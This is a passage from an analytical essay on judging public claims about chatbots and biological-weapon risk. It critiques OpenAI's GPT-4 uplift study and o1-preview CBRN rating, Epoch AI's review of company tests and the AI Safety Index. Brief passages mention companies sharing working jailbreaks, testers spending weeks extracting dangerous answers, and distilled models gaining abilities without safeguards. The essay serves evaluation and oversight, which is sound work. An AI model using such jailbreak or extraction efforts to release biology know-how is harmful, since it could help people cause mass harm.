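It is much harder to tell how well the Forum's agreement works. The Future of Life Institute called the details of its implementation and use "unclear" in late 2025, and the Forum's two updates in 2026 added little. The phrase "successfully shared" doesn't indicate how many exchanges took place. The Forum could publish a yearly total for each category, the typical delay between discovery and warning, and the number of warnings that led to a fix. Yearly totals would reveal very little to attackers, though a monthly count for biology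 might alert them to a new flaw.

Numbers alone wouldn't show whether the warnings were useful. The Forum, which claims "concrete" improvements, is an association of the companies that made them, and it cites no outside review. It could commission a reviewer to check how recipients responded to a sample of the warnings and attest to the findings.

The agreement also leaves out several important developers. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies. It described no exchanges with competitors by DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, only Chinese rules on reporting to the authorities, which mainly concern unlawful content. Z.ai said it had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular risks, such as biological ones.

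Adding the Chinese companies would be difficult. In the same report as the five biology cases, Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. It warns that models trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. If so, their developers particularly need warnings about biology, but Anthropic is unlikely to send them working jailbreaks. It could still tell them which kinds of question their models should refuse, since that would reveal much less.

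Sharing findings also creates a risk of collusion. Companies that discuss dangerous abilities could end up discussing release dates, or agree on a weak safeguard so that none of them has to pay for a better one. There is no public evidence that the Forum's members have done either. Even a well-meant common policy could make it harder for scientists to get legitimate questions answered, because at present, if one chatbot refuses, another may answer. An academic quoted by Wain-Hobson already worries that a company like Anthropic can decide that a type of research is dangerous and "just shut it down". Six companies using the same test prompts would have more power to do that.

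All six companies could also collude by keeping a serious flaw secret among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report to regulators, because companies would share less if it did. They probably would, but a company shouldn't be able to avoid reporting a flaw to regulators by telling its competitors instead. Lawmakers can address both concerns by basing the duty on the flaw and the harm it could cause, whether or not the company has warned anyone else.

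## Judging a risk claim from the public part alone

Most people who read that a chatbot could, or could not, help someone make a biological weapon will never see a company's private warnings or a government's briefings. They can still test the claim against the public evidence by working through six steps:

1. Write down the exact claim, including the model, the people and the task it covers.
2. Find the public evidence, and note what the publisher withheld and why.
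3. Ask what result would have led to a different verdict, and whether the testers named it beforehand.
4. Check the comparison group and the uncertainty.
5. Look for an attestation by someone who has seen the withheld material.
6. Write down what nobody can know from the public part.

The steps apply equally to alarming and reassuring claims. The third step matters most, because a test provides no evidence for a verdict if every possible score would have led to the same verdict. A developer that followed the STREAM standard would answer most of these questions in its system card.

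### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is a good study to practise on because it is detailed and critics have disputed what its numbers mean. It is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested GPT-4 and today's models are far more capable.

OpenAI claimed in its summary that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of people's answers about creating biological threats, and that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive. An inconclusive difference could be due to chance, but "at most" sets an upper limit, which needs different evidence. Some readers went further than either claim. One wrote in the title of a forum post that the report "finds no effect of current LLMs" on the viability of bioterrorism attacks, though he or she later added a note about a criticism of the statistics.

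The participants were 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly chose half of the experts and half of the students to have GPT-4 as well as the internet, which made four groups of 25. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks covering the stages from ideation to release. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

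Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, but OpenAI suspected that these gains might partly reflect GPT-4's tendency to write long answers. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 saved time, made the tasks feel easier or led to more original answers.

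OpenAI published these averages, its statistical methods and its security precautions, and referred readers to an appendix for raw data. It withheld the scoring rubric and all but one of the tasks because of information hazards. Readers can therefore check much of the arithmetic, but even a biologist can't check whether someone who scored 8 out of 10 was close to doing anything dangerous.

OpenAI also did not say how large an average gain would have changed its verdict, though it hoped that tests like this one would act as a "tripwire". It used a score of 8 as its main threshold for concern, tried others as well, and wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Without a figure set in advance, OpenAI's description of the result as "mild" is only its opinion.

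### The dispute over the statistics

OpenAI used *t-tests*, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap between two averages at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a gap significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Running many tests makes false alarms more likely, so OpenAI applied the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

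OpenAI ran a test for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two levels of expertise, which makes 50 tests if it counted them all. It doesn't state how many it used, and the number makes a large difference. The false-alarm rates below assume that the tests are independent.

| Tests counted | Chance of at least one false alarm, uncorrected | Corrected level for each test |
|---|---|---|
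| Total accuracy (1) | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy on each task, experts and students (10) | 40% | 0.5% |
| Every measure and task, experts and students (50) | 92% | 0.1% |

The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people in each group, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). At the 0.1% level, the gap has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. If the standard deviation on a task were a hypothetical 2 points, GPT-4 would have had to raise the average score by about 2.3 points for the stricter test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

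None of OpenAI's tests were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, and so made no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI should have used this test. He wrote that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas the whole study was about whether a chatbot makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had under-reported the risk, probably by accident.

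Marcus is right that the study had one main question. The correction is more useful for identifying which tasks and measures show an effect. But leaving it out is safe only if OpenAI chose total accuracy as its main measure before seeing the scores, and OpenAI mentions no such plan. Active Site largely avoided this kind of dispute by registering its main outcome before its trial began.

The footnote also allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it refers to the experts. If it does, and their 0.88-point gap only just passed a one-sided test, the standard error would be about 0.52 points (0.88 ÷ 1.68) and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. If the gap passed easily, the interval would be narrower.

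The true gain for experts could therefore have been close to zero or about twice the reported figure. "Not conclusive" was a fair description, but "at most a mild uplift" was harder to justify. The test Marcus preferred would make the result "significant", but the gap would still be 0.88 points, and nobody would know whether that is enough to matter.

His other calculations are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that five coin tosses all come up tails only one time in 32. But the task results aren't independent like coin tosses, because the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to have slightly better biologists, it would probably have been ahead on most of the tasks anyway, so the chance of it leading on all five without any help from GPT-4 is higher than one in 32.

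Marcus also suggested that GPT-4 made experts four times as likely to succeed at one task, because four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 points, compared with one of the 25 without it. If chance alone decided which five of the 50 experts scored that highly, the GPT-4 group would include at least four of them about 17% of the time. OpenAI also defined success as a score of 10, not 8.

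OpenAI had conceded some of this in the study itself. It wrote that significance tests mainly guard against false alarms, whereas missing a real danger could do much more harm, and that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects. One reason it didn't recruit more people was that every participant learns something about biological threats, but this precaution also made the study weaker evidence that the risk is low.

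The comparison between experts and students is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. Marcus concluded that experts were the greater worry, but their larger gain could be due to their knowledge, the missing safeguards or both.

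OpenAI's account includes no attestation. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, but that checks only the grading, not the conclusions. Readers can't tell whether the tasks tested the real obstacles to an attack or whether the rubric rewarded the details that matter most. Even someone with the full file couldn't tell whether the high scorers would have succeeded in a laboratory, because none of them did laboratory work.

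### Righetti on o1-preview

In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, published in autumn 2024, Luca Righetti examined OpenAI's decision to rate a new model, o1-preview, as medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, up from low. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could not have released a model rated high without first adding safeguards to lower the risk. The company argued that o1-preview was not high risk because making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model can't replace. Its evidence on those skills came from three multiple-choice tests.

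Righetti argued that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. He looked up how experts had done on each test:

| Test | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 74.5% for a near-final version, 81% for the final one | About 79%, using Google |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1% for a near-final version | Not published |
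| Planning DNA cloning | 39.4% for a near-final version | 60%, using specialist software |

The model did about as well as experts on the first test. OpenAI didn't mention the experts' score, but Righetti found it in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The second test had no expert score, so nobody could interpret the result. Righetti said that difficult tests often contain faulty questions, so 69% might already be as good as an expert. Only the cloning test showed a clear gap between the model and experts. It was designed to test whether models can help professional biologists, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a beginner.

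Righetti also thought it odd that four of the five models in OpenAI's chart scored exactly 39.4% on cloning. He believed the test had 41 questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives 39.4%. Thirteen correct answers out of 33 gives that score, and the public version that US AISI used has 33 questions. Ties between models are less surprising on such a short test. The score's 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 25% to 56%.

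A model's score when it works alone can also be a poor guide to how much it helps a person. Righetti used several OpenAI documents to piece together GPT-4o's results on long-form biology questions. The model scored about 0% by itself, but it seemed to raise novices' scores from 20–30% to 50–70%. He cautioned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the scoring between documents.

Righetti showed that OpenAI's public evidence did not support its conclusion. He did not claim that o1-preview deserved the high rating, and his critique could not have established that. He credited OpenAI with publishing enough for him to find the problem, and noted that other companies published much less.

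OpenAI had partly anticipated the criticism in its system card, where it described the tests as an early indicator and said it was developing laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos. It released the model before those evaluations were finished, and the ten-person pilot that Los Alamos researchers later published was too small to settle the question. OpenAI has since addressed one of Righetti's complaints by publishing expert scores for ProtocolQA in at least one card.

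Righetti worked for Open Philanthropy, which had funded two of the three benchmarks, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He disclosed this, and readers can use public sources to check his argument without trusting him.

### Ho and Berg on what the tests measure

In June 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked whether companies' tests measure the risk of an amateur making a biological weapon. They compared what eight companies had said publicly and found no published results of biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

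Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg thought a low score on these benchmarks was good evidence that a model added little risk, but that a high score was very ambiguous. Models had already outscored experts on most of these benchmarks.

Readers could say much less about the other tests. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 treated a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group as a sign of significant additional risk in its trial on planning the acquisition of a weapon. That group scored 25%, so people with the model would have needed 125% to reach the threshold, which was impossible unless scores could go above 100%.

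There may be an innocent explanation. Anthropic may have chosen the threshold before it knew the internet-only group's score, and the threshold would have been reachable if that group had scored 20% or less. Or the scale may have gone above 100%. Anthropic could have cleared this up without helping an attacker by publishing the range of possible scores.

Ho and Berg accepted that information hazards justified some secrecy, but not the omission of details like this one. They also thought companies had an incentive to test too little or under-report their findings. Of the eight companies, only Anthropic had published clear thresholds for individual biological tests, so even its confusing threshold was more than its competitors had provided.

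They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards. These conclusions are compatible because justifying a precaution takes much less evidence than establishing a danger. Anthropic called the safeguards precautionary and provisional.

Ho and Berg could show from the public documents that readers had to take much of the evidence on trust, but they could not tell whether the unpublished tests were sound. Walsh had the same difficulty with RAND's unpublished attack plans.

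### Peppin and colleagues on the evidence for alarm

Other critics thought the evidence for alarm was too weak. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025, first posted in December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the research on how AI affects biological risk. They recommended more precise threat models and experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions, and opposed relying on or mandating assessments that lack rigour.

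*How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the broad conclusion that the language models and biological AI tools of the time posed no immediate risk. The public evidence is weak, which supports the call for better experiments. The 2023 academic studies had no internet-only group, and the comparisons by RAND and OpenAI were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

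A review of published research can't establish that the risk was low, because researchers are more likely to withhold alarming results than reassuring ones. If five groups ran similar trials and the two that found a large effect kept their results private, a reviewer would find only the three null results. Outsiders don't know whether this has happened, so the public record is weak evidence for either high or low risk.

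The forum post says that OpenAI had reversed its own assessment by April 2025, when it concluded that its models were approaching high risk. That June, Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level. "Reversed" is too strong. The 2024 study was about GPT-4 and the warning was about later models, so OpenAI could have been right both times.

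The warning was also a forecast, so it doesn't show that Peppin and colleagues had misjudged the models of 2024. OpenAI's best answer to sceptics is its argument in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. That argument supports precaution but doesn't show how much a particular model helps.

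### Counting uplift trials

The Future of Life Institute took a simpler approach and counted the companies that reported an uplift trial. In the July 2025 edition of its index, one company in seven had done so. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), covers nine companies and reports that none of them conducted such trials on the flagship models selected for the index.

The change from one in seven companies to none in nine is poor evidence of a decline in these trials, because the count depends on which model the index selects for each company. Anthropic reported two trials on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The index's count of none could still be correct if it graded a different Claude model.

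The count also can't distinguish a company that ran no trial from one that kept its trial private or showed it only to a government. The Future of Life Institute used public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai). A company can correct the impression that it ran no trial by disclosing that the trial exists, without releasing the results.

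The index's findings on outside review are more useful for the fifth step. Its reviewers found that almost no company had its safety evaluations reviewed by a genuinely independent party. They also thought payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limited the independence of some outside testers. A paid tester can still be right, but readers should look for terms like SecureBio's, which stop a client from removing an unfavourable finding.

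Seven experts grade the companies for the index, but the Future of Life Institute publishes only the average grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, and readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on that grade or were sharply divided. Publishing the range of grades would show this without identifying any of the experts.

### Chatbot answers that readers could not see

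In April 2026 the *New York Times* reported experts' descriptions of chatbot answers that readers could not see in full. These descriptions are evidence that the experts found the answers worrying, but they do not measure uplift.

A newspaper with millions of readers has good reason not to print such answers. But its readers then depend on someone who has seen the full text to tell them whether the answers were correct and whether a beginner could have used them. The best judge would be an expert who had no part in obtaining the answers, because people who spend weeks trying to get a dangerous answer may overrate the one they get.

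Some other facts that help readers judge such a transcript are harmless to publish, such as how many conversations the testers had, whether they used the public version of the model and whether they compared its answers with an internet search. One dangerous answer in five attempts is very different from one in 5,000, although even one in 5,000 would matter if the answer were dangerous enough.

A company that disputes an account like this also has trouble proving its case safely in public. To prove an answer was wrong, it might have to publish both the answer and the correction, which would be worse than publishing the answer alone. To prove the information was already public, it would have to point to the source, creating an attention hazard. If it just says the answer was harmless, readers have another claim they can't check.

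Secrecy makes it hard for sceptics to refute a risk claim. They may suspect that the withheld answer is an ordinary textbook passage, but they can't prove it.

Readers who doubt a reassuring claim may suspect that o1-preview matched experts on the tacit knowledge test, but they can't show this without the questions or an expert score. A serious error can stay hidden even when a study is published in detail, as happened with Active Site's trial until Rodriguez and colleagues read the notebooks.

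A developer can usually arrange an attestation of its restricted evidence, and so can testers who have collected alarming transcripts, but an outside critic has no such evidence to show. When whoever holds the evidence could easily arrange an attestation and hasn't, readers should give the claim less weight, whether it is alarming or reassuring, but should not conclude that the opposite is true.
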